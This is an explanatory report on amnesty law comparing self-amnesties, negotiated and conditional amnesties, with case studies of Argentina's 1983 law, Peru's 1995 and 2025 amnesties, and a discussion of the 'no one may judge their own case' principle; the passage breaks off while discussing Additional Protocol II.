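# Self-amnesties compared with negotiated and conditional amnesties, and whether an AI system could tell them apart by who grants them to whom

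## What an amnesty does and how amnesties differ

An amnesty is a law or official act that ends or bars criminal liability, and sometimes civil liability, for a class of past offences. The word comes from the Greek *amnestia*, meaning oblivion. For more than two thousand years, rulers have granted amnesties to persuade rebels to surrender, free imprisoned dissidents, bring exiles home, get a dictator to leave office, or spare soldiers and policemen a trial for murder and torture.

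A self-amnesty covers the crimes of the people in power who grant it, or those of their agents. A negotiated amnesty is agreed between opposing parties as part of a peace settlement or a handover of power. A conditional amnesty requires each applicant to earn it, for example by telling the full truth, and the deciding body can refuse it or take it back. These categories overlap, since opposing parties can negotiate an amnesty with conditions.

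An amnesty can bar prosecutions that have not yet begun and cancel liability that a court has already established, according to *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2009), the guidance on amnesties that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote for UN staff. It applies only to crimes already committed. Immunity for future crimes would be, in OHCHR's phrase, "an invitation to violate the law".

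### Pardons, time limits, indemnities and permissions

A pardon forgives the punishment of a named person, usually after conviction, and leaves the conviction standing. An amnesty covers a class of people and often comes before any trial. Governments use the two words loosely, so a law's name is a poor guide to which one it grants. The Lomé agreement, which Sierra Leone's government and rebels signed in 1999 to end their civil war, promised all combatants an "absolute and free pardon". This was an amnesty, because it covered whole armed forces whether or not any court had tried their members.

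A statute of limitations sets a deadline for prosecuting an offence. It applies to everyone who commits that offence, and legislators normally fix it in advance. Argentina's "Full Stop" law of 1986 took this form, giving victims 60 days to bring new criminal complaints about the "dirty war", the military's campaign of killings and disappearances. OHCHR classes the law as a de facto amnesty because it applied only to one set of past crimes and had the same effect as an explicit bar on prosecution.

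An indemnity act protects officials, and sometimes people who helped them, from prosecution or lawsuits over what they did on duty, typically during martial law or another emergency. Where it covers past crimes, it has the same effect as an amnesty but a more respectable name. The distinction affects the statistics later in this report because Mallinder and Shaw (2024) leave official immunities and indemnities out of their count in *Amnesties, Conflict and Peace Agreement Database*.

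An amnesty also differs from a law that makes conduct lawful. If a decree authorises the police to shoot curfew-breakers on sight, an officer who does so has committed no crime under that country's law, so there is nothing to amnesty.

### Does an amnesty legalize the crime?

An amnesty usually leaves the criminal code as it was and gives up only the state's power to punish past crimes. Opponents of an amnesty for state killers often say that the government has legalized murder, but killing a prisoner is usually still murder under the law, and an officer who kills one next month can go to prison for it. Mallinder (2024), in *Amnesties for Political Crimes*, observes that amnesties generally convey that the people they cover did something wrong. (Louise Mallinder is a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, and most of the figures in this field come from her databases.) An amnesty can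 therefore insult a dissident. Joinet (1985), in *Study on Amnesty Laws*, a report to the UN, pointed out that granting amnesty to someone jailed for his opinions concedes that his conduct was criminal. He noted that some countries' laws let such a prisoner refuse the amnesty or ask a court to reopen his case.

A stricter doctrine gives the complaint more support. Joinet defined amnesty in the legal sense as a measure under which the conduct "is deemed not to have constituted an offence", whether or not a court has already convicted the person. In systems that follow this view, the power belongs to the legislature, because only the body that defines crimes can remove the criminal character of an act. National courts then treat a torturer who benefits from such a law as never having committed torture. Even so, this legal fiction covers only a fixed set of past acts and does not permit new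 ones.

Argentina's Congress annulled the Full Stop law and a companion law in 2003, and the Supreme Court upheld the annulment two years later. The killings had been crimes when the officers committed them, so annulling the laws left the original offences open to prosecution. If the military government had permitted the killings by decree at the time, later prosecutors would have faced the principle of legality, which Lenta (2023) describes in *Amnesties, Transitional Justice and the Rule of Law* as the principle that a state should not punish people for acts that were lawful when they did them. A victim's claim for damages may also survive an amnesty. Joinet found that amnesty laws generally preserve victims' rights unless they expressly remove them.

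For a family whose son the police killed, it makes little difference whether the law permitted the killing beforehand or excused it afterwards, because nobody stands trial either way. Officers who confidently expect an amnesty may also behave much as if they had permission. It therefore makes sense to define *illegitimate legalization* broadly, as the use of valid legal form to excuse or authorise abuses that those who control the law committed or ordered. This definition covers both a decree that authorises killings and a self-amnesty that excuses them.

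### What varies from one amnesty to the next

The grantor is the person or body whose decision gives an amnesty legal force. Since the Second World War, this has usually been an executive issuing a decree or a parliament passing an act, and Joinet thought the executive held more of this power in more authoritarian regimes. The formal grantor does not always set the terms. The government and the Revolutionary United Front negotiated the terms of the Lomé amnesty, and Parliament voted them into law a week later. Who granted that amnesty depends on whether the vote or the negotiation counts as the grant.

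The beneficiaries of an amnesty are the people it frees from liability. Mallinder reports that most amnesties for political crimes benefit opponents of the state, and about a third also benefit the state's own agents. Of the 289 amnesties connected with armed conflict in an earlier count, Mallinder's *Amnesties and Inclusive Political Settlements* (2018), 72 covered state actors and 14 covered only state actors. The 14 is not a count of self-amnesties, because a new government may amnesty the old government's soldiers, and a government that wants to protect its own men has good reason to write the law in general terms. Joinet warned of "reciprocal" laws, nominally for both sides, whose main purpose is impunity for officials. Chile's 1978 decree applied, with some exceptions, to "all individuals who performed illegal acts" under the state of siege, but it chiefly protected the military government's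 killers and torturers.

Timing matters because it affects who fears prosecution. PeaceRep, the research consortium that publishes the data, summarises the latest edition of the database in *Amnesties*. Governments granted 44 per cent of the conflict-related amnesties during a war with no negotiations in view, often to tempt fighters to surrender. Another 23 per cent implemented a comprehensive peace agreement, and 12 per cent came after such an agreement, often without any basis in its text. In her 2018 report, Mallinder found state actors among the beneficiaries of 43 per cent of the post-agreement amnesties, a larger share than during the fighting. Her explanation is that officers face little risk of prosecution while their side holds power, and start to want protection when it has to share or surrender that power.

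Amnesties also differ in which crimes they cover. They commonly cover rebellion, treason and desertion, and this is mostly uncontroversial. The dispute is over genocide, crimes against humanity, serious war crimes, torture, forced disappearance and extrajudicial killing. According to PeaceRep, 41 per cent of conflict-related amnesties extend to international crimes and serious human rights violations, and 26 per cent contain some exclusion for them. These figures are less certain than they look, because legislators almost never state that a law covers a crime such as torture. Mallinder and Shaw therefore infer coverage from court rulings and from UN and human rights reports, and they think their method probably undercounts.

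A blanket amnesty covers a whole group with no individual examination and no conditions. Other amnesties require people to hand in weapons, renounce violence or commit no further offences, and those who don't comply lose the protection. Conditions that serve victims are much rarer. Of the conflict-related amnesties, 13 per cent required individuals to contribute to truth, justice or reparations.

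Amnesties differ in who checks whether their conditions are met. Some laws apply automatically to anyone who fits the description. Under others, a court decides case by case as prosecutions come up, or a special commission examines applications. Sudan's 1972 law had a commission that advised the president, who made the final decision. Lenta notes that amnesty laws often state their criteria precisely and leave officials' decisions open to judicial review, unlike the US president's pardon power, which courts cannot review. Judges can also narrow an amnesty by interpretation. Chilean courts read the 1978 decree so narrowly that cases went ahead despite it.

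Much of the modern argument about these choices belongs to transitional justice, the methods societies use to seek accountability, peace or reconciliation after dictatorship or political violence. These methods include trials, reparations, the removal of compromised officials, and truth commissions, which are temporary official bodies that investigate a period of abuse, hear from victims and perpetrators, and publish their findings. A truth commission normally cannot convict anyone, but some have had a say over amnesty. Mallinder, in *Can Amnesties and International Justice be Reconciled?*, describes an arrangement in which applicants may have to disclose all their crimes first, and can lose the amnesty and face prosecution if they hold back. People disagree about whether amnesty belongs among the methods of transitional justice. Mallinder (2023), in *Amnesties and Transitional Justice*,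 writes that some think it can help to bring peace and reconciliation, while others see it as plain impunity.

### Origin and terms are separate questions

Amnesties differ in where they come from and in what they demand. Rulers may grant an amnesty to themselves or negotiate it with others, and either kind may be conditional or unconditional, which gives four possibilities. Writers on amnesty often confuse the two distinctions by treating self-amnesties as the opposite of amnesties that perpetrators must earn.

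| | No conditions | Conditions that each person must meet |
|---|---|---|
| **Imposed by the beneficiaries** | Chile, 1978: a military government's decree that protected its own agents | No clear example |
| **Bargained between opponents** | Sierra Leone, 1999: the Lomé agreement's pardon for all combatants | South Africa, 1995: amnesty only for applicants who disclosed their crimes to the Amnesty Committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) |

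Peru's 1995 amnesty laws belong with Chile's decree, and Colombia's 2016 peace accord, with its Special Jurisdiction for Peace (SJP), belongs with South Africa's amnesty. The bottom row shows that how an amnesty originates does not determine its terms. Both amnesties there came from bargains between enemies, but one required a full confession while the other set no conditions.

The empty cell is probably not an accident, because people who write the terms of their own amnesty have little reason to make them strict. In Mallinder's 2018 data, state actors were more likely than armed groups to get unconditional amnesty. This is only suggestive, since the figure covers every amnesty that helped state agents, including those their opponents agreed to. A junta could order its officers to register their crimes with a commission it had chosen. It is debatable whether that amnesty would count as conditional,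 because the same people would set the condition, judge whether the officers had met it, and waive it when it became inconvenient.

Rulers are much more willing to attach conditions to an amnesty when the beneficiaries are their opponents. Poland's communist government did so in 1984, after martial law. Opponents whom the police had not yet identified could receive amnesty if they came forward within three months, promised in writing to stop their activities, and disclosed the nature, place and date of what they had done. These terms offered amnesty in exchange for truth, but they look a good deal like a police measure, so requiring disclosure does not guarantee a just amnesty.

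The Polish law also does not fit the table, because its beneficiaries neither imposed it nor bargained for it. Nor do most wartime offers to rebels, which make up 44 per cent of conflict-related amnesties and which governments generally grant on their own authority. The four cells cover only amnesties that the beneficiaries helped to make, where self-dealing is a concern.

### How common amnesties are

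Amnesties are very common. The edition of Mallinder's Amnesty Law Database described by Mallinder and Shaw holds 699 from 1945 to 2023. Its section on armed conflict contains 318, from 94 countries, between January 1990 and November 2023. The database also has 374 amnesties for political crimes from 1990 to 2023, of which 100 had nothing to do with armed conflict. Over the last decade there have generally been fewer than ten a year, compared with an average of about eleven for the whole period. Settled democracies still grant them, as Spain did in 2024 over the Catalan independence campaign. In *How States Use Amnesties in Peace Agreements*, Mallinder (2026) counts 120 peace agreements that commit the parties to an amnesty, in 47 countries, between 1990 and 2024.

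The totals are more reliable than the breakdowns. In the 2018 edition, 37 per cent of conflict-related amnesties were unconditional and 22 per cent covered international crimes. The current figures are 52 and 41 per cent. The count has grown by only 29 amnesties, far too few to move the percentages that much, so changes in coding or selection must account for much of the difference. It would be rash to conclude that states have become twice as lenient. The count also excludes indemnity acts, which protect officials, so it will tend to understate how often states shield their own people.

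Hundreds of amnesties differ on many points, so comparing them requires a way to decide which differences matter. The grantor test evaluates an amnesty by who grants it to whom, while the scope test evaluates it by which crimes it covers, whoever granted it. The question is how well the grantor test can separate laws that wrongly excuse state violence from amnesties that a society may have good reason to accept, and whether an AI system designed to follow the law could use it to do so.

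## Self-amnesty

In 1998 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Peru to compensate the family of Ernesto Castillo Páez, a student who had disappeared after his arrest, and to find and punish those responsible. A Peruvian amnesty law was an obstacle to punishing them. Sergio García Ramírez, a Mexican judge on the court, agreed with the order but wrote in a separate opinion that it did not condemn every amnesty. He wrote that governments often present amnesty laws as peace measures. To tell these laws apart, he said, one should look at the circumstances in which a government issued the law, how it adopted the law, and how effective the law is.

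On this basis he distinguished self-amnesties, which are laws "promulgated by and for those in power", from amnesties that result from a peace process, have a democratic base and a reasonable scope, and protect members of rival factions but still allow punishment of acts so egregious that no faction defends them. In *Concurring Opinion of Judge Sergio García Ramírez*, García Ramírez (2001) repeated the distinction and classed Peru's Law 26479 as a self-amnesty.

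The two descriptions are not exact opposites, because "by and for those in power" covers only who made the law and whom it helps, while the description of the acceptable kind also limits the crimes it may cover. Sierra Leone's Lomé pardon fits neither, since enemies negotiated it and it covered atrocities on all sides. An amnesty can also be by those in power but not for them, as when a dictator frees dissidents. García Ramírez did not explain how to weigh his factors either, though they all point the same way for Argentina in 1983 and Peru in 1995.

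### Argentina, 1983

The armed forces had ruled Argentina since 1976. After they lost the Falklands War in June 1982, their authority collapsed, and they called elections for 30 October 1983. In April 1983 the junta of army, navy and air force commanders published a document that declared the disappeared legally dead and left the military's conduct to the judgment of history. On 22 September, about five weeks before the vote, President Reynaldo Bignone, a general installed by the army, signed Law 22.924, the "National Pacification" law. Argentina had no Congress, so the military both wrote and enacted the law.

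The law was nominally reciprocal, like those Joinet warned about two years later. It ended prosecutions for crimes with a terrorist or subversive motive committed between 25 May 1973 and 17 June 1982, and extended the benefit to crimes of any kind committed to prevent or stop subversion. But it excluded members of guerrilla organisations who were not living legally and openly in the country, which shut out those in exile or in hiding. It also ended civil claims. Nobody could summon or question a person suspected of these acts, or even a person thought to know about them, and judges had to reject new complaints without examining them.

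The amnesty became an election issue because Argentina's penal code, like many others, gives a defendant the benefit of the most lenient law in force at any time between the offence and the judgment. Ítalo Luder, the Peronist candidate, concluded that the amnesty would still protect the officers even if Congress repealed it. Raúl Alfonsín, his main opponent, promised to have it annulled, and won the election.

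In December the new Congress passed Law 23.040, which repealed the amnesty as unconstitutional, declared it incurably void, and stated that the rule of the most lenient law did not apply to it. In 1985 a federal court tried nine former commanders and convicted five. In 2010 a court convicted Bignone, who had signed the amnesty, of kidnappings and torture at the Campo de Mayo army base, crimes the amnesty would have covered.

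Hardly anyone defends Law 22.924, but one cannot tell from this case whether a self-amnesty is objectionable because dictators made it or because its makers benefited from it. Nobody had elected the junta, so all of its laws had the first defect, whether or not they benefited its members.

### Peru, 1995

Peru's amnesty laws came from an elected Congress. On the night of 3 November 1991, six men in balaclavas broke into a building in the Barrios Altos district of Lima during a party to raise money for repairs. They made the guests lie on the floor and shot at them for about two minutes, killing 15 and seriously wounding four. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001), the killers belonged to the Colina Group, an army death squad, and were apparently taking revenge on supposed members of Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents the state had been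 fighting since 1980. Peru admitted these facts in 2001, after a change of government, so the court never had to test them in a contested hearing.

A Senate committee began to investigate the massacre, but President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress in April 1992, and the new Congress elected that November did not resume the inquiry. The case made no serious progress until April 1995, when a prosecutor, Ana Cecilia Magallanes, accused five army men. One was General Julio Salazar Monroe, the head of the National Intelligence Service, who refused to answer her summons, saying he had the rank of a minister. Judge Antonia Saquicuray opened a formal investigation on 19 April. The military high command stopped her from questioning suspects already in prison, and the military courts asked the Supreme Court to give them the case.

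Peru's Congress acted before the Supreme Court could rule. In the early hours of 14 June 1995 it adopted Law 26479, which nobody had announced or debated in public. The president promulgated it immediately, and it came into force the next day. It freed soldiers, police and civilians from liability for human rights violations between 1980 and 1995, whether they were under investigation, on trial or already serving a sentence. The law released eight men imprisoned for the killings of nine students and a professor whom the Colina Group had taken from La Cantuta university in 1992.

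On 16 June Saquicuray refused to apply the law to her case. The Peruvian constitution requires judges to disregard laws they think unconstitutional, and she found that the amnesty violated both the constitution and the American Convention. Within hours the prosecutor general, Blanca Nélida Colán, told a press conference that the case was closed and that judges and prosecutors who disobeyed the amnesty could face trial. The defendants appealed. The prosecutor assigned to the appeal, Carlos Arturo Mansilla, sided with Saquicuray, and the appeal court set a hearing for 3 July.

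Congress then passed Law 26492 before the hearing could take place. The law barred judges from reviewing the amnesty and required them all to apply it. It also extended the amnesty to officials not yet charged. On 14 July the appeal court closed the Barrios Altos case, holding that the separation of powers prevented judges from setting aside Congress's laws. It also ordered the judiciary's internal control body to investigate Saquicuray.

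The sequence of events is better evidence of self-dealing than the wording of the laws. Law 26479 was general, and a defender could have called it a way to bring a long war to a close. But Congress passed Law 26492 within weeks of one judge's ruling, and the new law overrode that ruling. South Africa's outgoing white-minority government also pushed an indemnity act past parliamentary opposition in 1992, so the pattern is not limited to Latin American strongmen.

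Only later events showed how far up the chain of command the protection reached. *Peru's Amnesty Law*, by Burt, who monitored Peru's human rights trials for years, describes the 1995 Congress as under Fujimori's control. After the Inter-American Court ruled in 2001 that the laws had no legal effect, Peruvian prosecutors reopened the cases, and in 2009 a court sentenced Fujimori to 25 years for the Barrios Altos and La Cantuta killings. The president who promulgated the amnesty within hours was thus protecting himself. In June 1995 an observer could see that the head of intelligence was accused, but could not have proved the president's part, because the amnesty had just ended the investigation most likely to reveal it. Argentina's ban on questioning suspects had the same effect. A self-amnesty that works suppresses the evidence that would identify it as one, so anyone judging a new amnesty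 has to rely on circumstantial signs, such as haste, secrecy and open cases against senior officials.

### Judging one's own case

Every amnesty helps people who broke the law, so there has to be some further reason for treating self-amnesties as a category of their own. The usual reason is an old maxim of procedure, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, or no one may be judge in their own case. The argument can be set out in steps:

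1. Nobody may decide a case in which they have a personal stake.
2. An amnesty decides cases, because it settles that certain people will not answer for certain crimes.
3. The grantors of a self-amnesty have a personal stake in those cases.
4. A decision that breaks the maxim does not bind anybody else.
5. So a self-amnesty does not bind later courts or governments.

James Madison gave the standard defence of the first premise in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution. A judge's interest in his own case would certainly bias his judgment, he wrote, and might well corrupt his integrity. The maxim applies even to an honest judge who decides correctly, since the other party cannot know that he did.

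The best-known use of the maxim against clemency is a short US Justice Department opinion. Mary Lawton, then an acting assistant attorney general, wrote it on 5 August 1974, four days before Richard Nixon resigned. The US Constitution lets the president pardon federal offences "except in cases of impeachment" and does not mention self-pardons. Lawton concluded that a president cannot pardon himself because "no one may be a judge in his own case". She gave no other ground, and no court has ruled on the point.

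Lawton also noted that a president could get around her conclusion by declaring himself temporarily unable to serve, receiving a pardon from the vice-president as acting president, and then taking his office back. This would formally satisfy the maxim, but the president would still escape trial through the power of the presidency. Nixon did not try it, though Gerald Ford, his former vice-president, pardoned him a month after he resigned. Ford denied making a deal. The third premise is therefore easy to evade if it refers only to the person who signs. It has to cover people who sign for someone else's benefit, and then the argument depends on evidence about loyalty and pressure.

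Critics of amnesties tend to overlook how the fourth premise limits the argument. It shows only that somebody other than the beneficiaries must decide whether to grant an amnesty. Similarly, when an interested judge decides a lawsuit, the normal remedy is a new hearing before a different judge, not an automatic win for the other side. The argument therefore allows a disinterested parliament to pass the junta's text word for word. Anyone who thinks that no parliament may excuse torture needs a separate argument about torture.

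In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule attacks the first premise, arguing that American constitutional law constantly breaks the maxim, often for good reasons. Members of Congress set congressional pay. Each house judges disputes over its own members' elections, and federal judges hear lawsuits about judges' salaries. Officials in one agency may investigate, prosecute and decide the same matter. Each arrangement secures something else of value, such as independence or expertise, or avoids giving the decision to a worse body. In Vermeule's view, impartiality is one good among several, and the maxim cannot settle a question of institutional design by itself.

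This objection is serious, and Lawton's opinion is vulnerable to it because she relied on the maxim alone. But most self-amnesties still fare badly under the cost-benefit weighing that Vermeule recommends. In Argentina the new Congress was only weeks away, and the junta acted when it did because it expected that Congress to decide differently. An amnesty is also much harder to undo than excessive legislative pay, which legislators can lose at the next vote. Because of the most-lenient-law rule, Argentina's Congress had to go beyond ordinary repeal. The first premise survives as a presumption that a decision benefiting its makers needs a justification they could offer to the people it harms. The most plausible justification is that the rulers would not otherwise have given up power, but this was weak in Argentina, where the junta had already called the election.

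Other critics reject the second premise. They argue that granting an amnesty is not judging, so the maxim applies to courts and not to Congress. A judge finds facts and applies existing law to them, while a legislature that passes an amnesty makes a political decision to stop punishing, without any finding about anybody. Peru's constitution lists amnesty among the powers of Congress, and the appeal court that overruled Saquicuray reasoned along these lines.

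The narrower of two replies is that some amnesties do a court's work. Law 26492 ended one appeal that was already on a court's calendar, and its drafters knew which one. Madison, in the same essay, compared many acts of legislation to judicial decisions and legislators to parties in the causes they decide. The other reply is that the principle applies even if granting an amnesty isn't judging. A trustee who sells trust property to himself has not judged anything, yet courts will usually undo the sale, even at a fair price, because he held his power for other people's benefit. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade, in his own opinion in Barrios Altos at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, called self-amnesty laws an offence against the rule of law itself, a charge that does not depend on whether amnesty counts as judging. If the trustee comparison is right, the second premise can be dropped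 with little loss to the argument.

The third premise is that the grantors have a personal stake. This was literally true of Bignone and Fujimori, but it becomes doubtful when the crimes are decades old and the legislators did not give the orders.

### Peru, 2025

Thirty years after Fujimori's laws, Peru passed another amnesty for the same war. The Congreso de la República's *Ley Nº 32419* (2025), published on 14 August 2025, grants amnesty to members of the armed forces, the police and the self-defence committees for their part in the fight against terrorism between 1980 and 2000. The committees were village militias that fought on the state's side. According to Infobae's *Indira Huilca presenta proyecto para derogar la ley de amnistía* (2026), one of the law's two articles gives a general amnesty to those accused, investigated or put on trial, and the other gives a "humanitarian" amnesty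 to those over 70 who already have a sentence.

A truth commission found that about 70,000 people died in the conflict and held Shining Path responsible for 54 per cent of the abuses and the state for 35 per cent, according to Burt. Peru prosecuted the insurgents it captured, but no state agent went to prison for good until the courts set aside the 1995 laws. The first convictions came in 2006, when a court found four policemen guilty of the disappearance of Castillo Páez, the student whose case had prompted García Ramírez's definition. More than 150 cases had reached the courts by 2025.

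UN experts estimated that the new law could affect 156 cases with final judgments and 600 trials in progress, according to Justice Info's *Peru's president rejects court order on police amnesty*. Peru's National Human Rights Coordinator, a coalition of NGOs, counted 900 or more soldiers and police who could be affected, a figure cited in a repeal bill before the Congreso de la República. The bill names men convicted over the massacres at Accomarca and Cayara among them. The law lists no excluded crimes, and in *Exp. 00098 2023 3 5001 JR PE 0* (2025), a Peruvian criminal case, eight men accused of rape asked the court to apply it to them.

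The government argued that the law would end an injustice to old soldiers. President Dina Boluarte signed it on 13 August at a ceremony with members of the armed forces, where she called it "a message of peace, not of divisiveness", according to *Peru's President*, a report by the state news agency Andina. Supporters also appeal to a defendant's right to trial within a reasonable time, since some of these cases have been open for decades. Burt accepts that the trials have been slow but attributes much of the delay to the state, which cut the prosecutors' funding after 2006 and gave the specialised court so many other cases that the Accomarca trial alone took six years. Two senior officers convicted in that trial have never been caught. A government that cites delay to excuse its own soldiers has a weaker claim if the state caused that delay.

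Before the amnesty became law, the Inter-American Court had ordered Peru to suspend the bill and, if it passed, not to apply it while the court examined it. Boluarte replied that Peru would not allow the court to intervene. In October 2025 the court found that the amnesty and Law 32107, a 2024 law that set time limits on prosecuting older crimes against humanity, breached its earlier rulings on Barrios Altos and La Cantuta. It urged Peruvian judges to apply neither law.

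Peruvian judges can still decline to apply a law that they find unconstitutional, as Saquicuray did in 1995, under a power called *control difuso*. *Control difuso, judicial review a la Ley 32,419* (Chávez Tamariz, 2025) applies the term to a ruling of 9 September on a retired general who sought amnesty for a disappearance in Huanta in 1990. By the end of the year, at least five judges had declined to apply one or both laws, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Peru 2025*. In a further parallel with 1995, three judges who convicted former policemen over killings at the Castro Castro prison in 1992 now face a disciplinary complaint from Fernando Rospigliosi, a senator in the Fujimori movement, who accuses them of ignoring both laws.

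The law's future now depends on Peru's Constitutional Tribunal. The national ombudsman's office, which had supported the bill in committee, asked the Tribunal in September 2025 to strike it down, and the Tribunal heard the case in March 2026. *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law* (Martinez, 2026) reports that all seven magistrates have voted, the last two on 2 December. The judgment was still unpublished in early December 2026. La República's *Ley de Amnistía* (2026) reports that one magistrate, Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse, expected it before the end of the year and would not confirm rumours of four votes against the law. Striking down a law takes five votes, so if the rumours are true, the amnesty will survive even though most of the court thinks it unconstitutional.

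That outcome would also take away the power judges have used to refuse to apply the amnesty. Peruvian procedure forbids judges to set aside a law once the Tribunal has upheld it in a case of this kind, as Gutiérrez Ticse explained in remarks quoted in La República's *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia* (2026). Law 26492 imposed the same bar by statute in 1995. A judge hearing a disappearance case would then face a national rule requiring her to apply the amnesty and an international ruling against applying it.

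Critics doubt that the Tribunal is independent of the legislators whose law it is reviewing, because Congress elects the Tribunal's members. Gutiérrez Ticse answers, in Infobae's *El TC ya tomó una decisión sobre la ley de amnistía* (2026), that politicians also choose US Supreme Court justices and that his votes do not follow the parties that chose him. The Tribunal has already sided with Congress once, when it upheld the time-limits law in December 2025.

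Congress has meanwhile come to rely less on amnesty. Law 32735 moves a wide range of cases against soldiers and police to the military courts (Latina Noticias, *Congreso oficializa ley que excluye a policías y militares de ser juzgados*, 2026). Ordinary judges must close such cases within 30 working days of a request, and convictions that are not yet final lose their effect. The law does not forgive anyone, so it is not an amnesty. A soldier's victims may see little difference, however, because the institution that employed him now judges him.

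### Whose amnesty was it?

Law 32419 came from those in power, but it is harder to say whether it was also for them. Boluarte held no power between 1980 and 2000, and neither did most of the legislators. Voters elected this Congress in an ordinary election in 2021, about twenty years after Fujimori fell. Many beneficiaries are retired, and some are in prison. On a strict reading, the law does not meet the second half of García Ramírez's phrase.

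Burt still calls the amnesty impunity, partly because of the individuals behind it. Two of its loudest advocates in Congress were José Williams, a retired general, and Jorge Montoya, a retired admiral. Williams was tried over the 1985 Accomarca massacre, and the court acquitted him while convicting both his superiors and soldiers under his command. The acquittal already protects him in that case, so he seems to be motivated more by loyalty to former comrades than by fear of prison. Two retired officers among 130 legislators do not make Congress a body of defendants.

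Her other reason is political. Boluarte depended on a loose alliance with right-wing blocs that favoured the military, and she was under suspicion because security forces had killed 50 people during protests against her government in 2022 and 2023. The amnesty does not cover those deaths, but it could keep her allies and show serving officers that the state would protect them. Burt calls this a pact. If it was, it helped Boluarte very little, because Congress removed her two months after she signed the amnesty.

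The way the 2025 law was adopted counts against it more clearly than who made it. The Permanent Commission, a small group of legislators that acts for Congress during a recess, gave the bill its final approval with a handful of votes. The state enacted it in defiance of an international court order, and no victims' organisation had agreed to it. García Ramírez considered how an amnesty was adopted as well as who was involved, and the 2025 law's adoption was much more like that of Fujimori's law than that of a peace settlement.

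Peru's amnesty law could be called a self-amnesty if "self" means the state and not just the people who pass the law. It excused the state's own soldiers, police and militiamen and none of the insurgents, which puts it in the small class of conflict amnesties that protect only the state's side. But this wider definition also covers Argentina's Full Stop law of 1986, which protected agents of the state who were old enemies of the Congress that passed it. That Congress had annulled the junta's amnesty three years earlier, and the president had put the commanders on trial. Congress passed the law under pressure from restless officers, some of whom would have been glad to remove it from office.

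## Negotiated amnesty

A negotiated amnesty is an exchange between opponents, each of whom can refuse the terms and carry on without them. By contrast, the officers whom Argentina's Full Stop law protected offered Congress nothing in return except an end to their own unrest. The amnesty must be part of what the opponents agree, and the law that puts it into force must match the agreement. If a legislature later frees people whom the agreement left open to prosecution, it is making a separate amnesty.

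An opposition that the rulers created or control cannot refuse anything, so it doesn't count as a party to a negotiation. This is why lawyers still argue over Brazil's 1979 amnesty, which its defenders call a bargain with the opposition although a military-dominated Congress passed it. But the definition of a negotiated amnesty cannot require freedom from threats, since enemies usually make peace to avoid more fighting.

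In a negotiated amnesty, rebels give up their weapons and the territory they hold, a ruler gives up his office, and a government gives up its power to punish people for rebelling. When both sides have committed atrocities, each also gives up the chance to see the other's men on trial, though the negotiators lose very little by this. The families of the dead want those trials most, but they rarely take part in the negotiations because they have no army and cannot hold up the peace by refusing to sign. Colombia's negotiators were unusual in hearing delegations of victims before the 2016 accord, and even those victims had no veto.

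Two armed groups that have both massacred villagers can excuse each other, and both benefit. The maxim that nobody should judge their own case offers little protection here, because each side has an excellent reason to acquit the other, like two defendants sitting as judges in each other's trials. An elected government can claim to speak for the villagers. That claim has some weight if they voted for it and its own soldiers did none of the killing, but much less if the government needs the amnesty as badly as the rebels do.

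### The bargain in numbers

The usual defence of negotiated amnesties is that without them the fighting would go on and kill more people. An invented example shows when that is true.

A general who rules a country is fighting a civil war. Keeping power is worth 50 to him, a safe retirement is worth 30, and prison is worth −50. He thinks fighting on gives him a 60 per cent chance of keeping power and a 40 per cent chance of defeat and prison, which is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10. He thinks resigning without an amnesty is equally likely to lead to prison or a safe retirement, which is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10, so he fights on.

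More generally, if *q* is the chance that he goes to prison after resigning, resigning is worth 30 − 80*q*. This is more than 10 only when *q* is below one quarter. An amnesty can end the war if it brings *q* below one quarter.

| What the other side offers | Value of resigning | Value of fighting on | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | −10 | 10 | Fights on |
| An amnesty he trusts completely | 30 | 10 | Resigns |
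| An amnesty he thinks has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing and leaving him in prison | 6 | 10 | Fights on |
| A guaranteed short sentence that he values at 15 | 15 | 10 | Resigns |
| An amnesty he trusts, which he could still get after a defeat | 30 | 42 | Fights on |

In some cases an amnesty would not change the general's decision. If he already thought his risk of prison was only 10 per cent, he would resign anyway, and the amnesty would needlessly deny his victims a trial. Argentina's junta, which had already called an election, was probably close to this position. If he were 90 per cent sure of winning the war, fighting on would be worth 40, and even a perfect amnesty would not persuade him to resign.

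The short sentence shows that a full amnesty can be more than the peace requires. In practice, the other side does not know the general's numbers, and he has good reason to claim that he will accept only complete immunity. Negotiators who believe him may give up trials that they could have kept.

The general also has to believe the promise. Once he hands over his army, the new government has little reason to protect him and may win votes by prosecuting him. Some arrangements make the promise more credible. If the amnesty covers both sides, the new rulers would expose their own men to prosecution by annulling it. The general's party may keep seats in parliament or posts in the army, or a foreign power may guarantee the deal. The same arrangements make an unjust amnesty harder for a later democracy to undo.

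The last row gives the case against offering amnesty too freely. If the general expects the same terms after a defeat, he no longer fears losing, and fighting on becomes worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. An article from FriEnt, a German network of peace and development organisations, extends this argument to future rebels. According to the article, civil wars recur mainly because former enemies cannot trust each other to keep a deal, and blanket amnesties make this worse by showing that extreme violence goes unpunished. The bargaining argument therefore supports an offer that expires and that the other side will honour, but not a habit of forgiving whoever fights longest.

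### Article 6(5) of Additional Protocol II

States adopted Additional Protocol II in 1977 to extend the Geneva Conventions' protections in civil wars. Under its Article 6(5), the authorities in power at the end of hostilities "shall endeavour to grant the broadest possible amnesty" to people who took part in the conflict or were detained because of it. No other multilateral treaty mentions amnesty explicitly, so defenders of generous peace deals rely heavily on this article. The dispute is over whether the "broadest possible" amnesty includes war crimes.

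Read literally, it does, since the article contains no exceptions. Some governments at the drafting conference also wanted states to have discretion over amnesties. Acosta López (2024), in *Seeking balance*, notes that Spain and what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo said that amnesties should respect each country's processes and interests.

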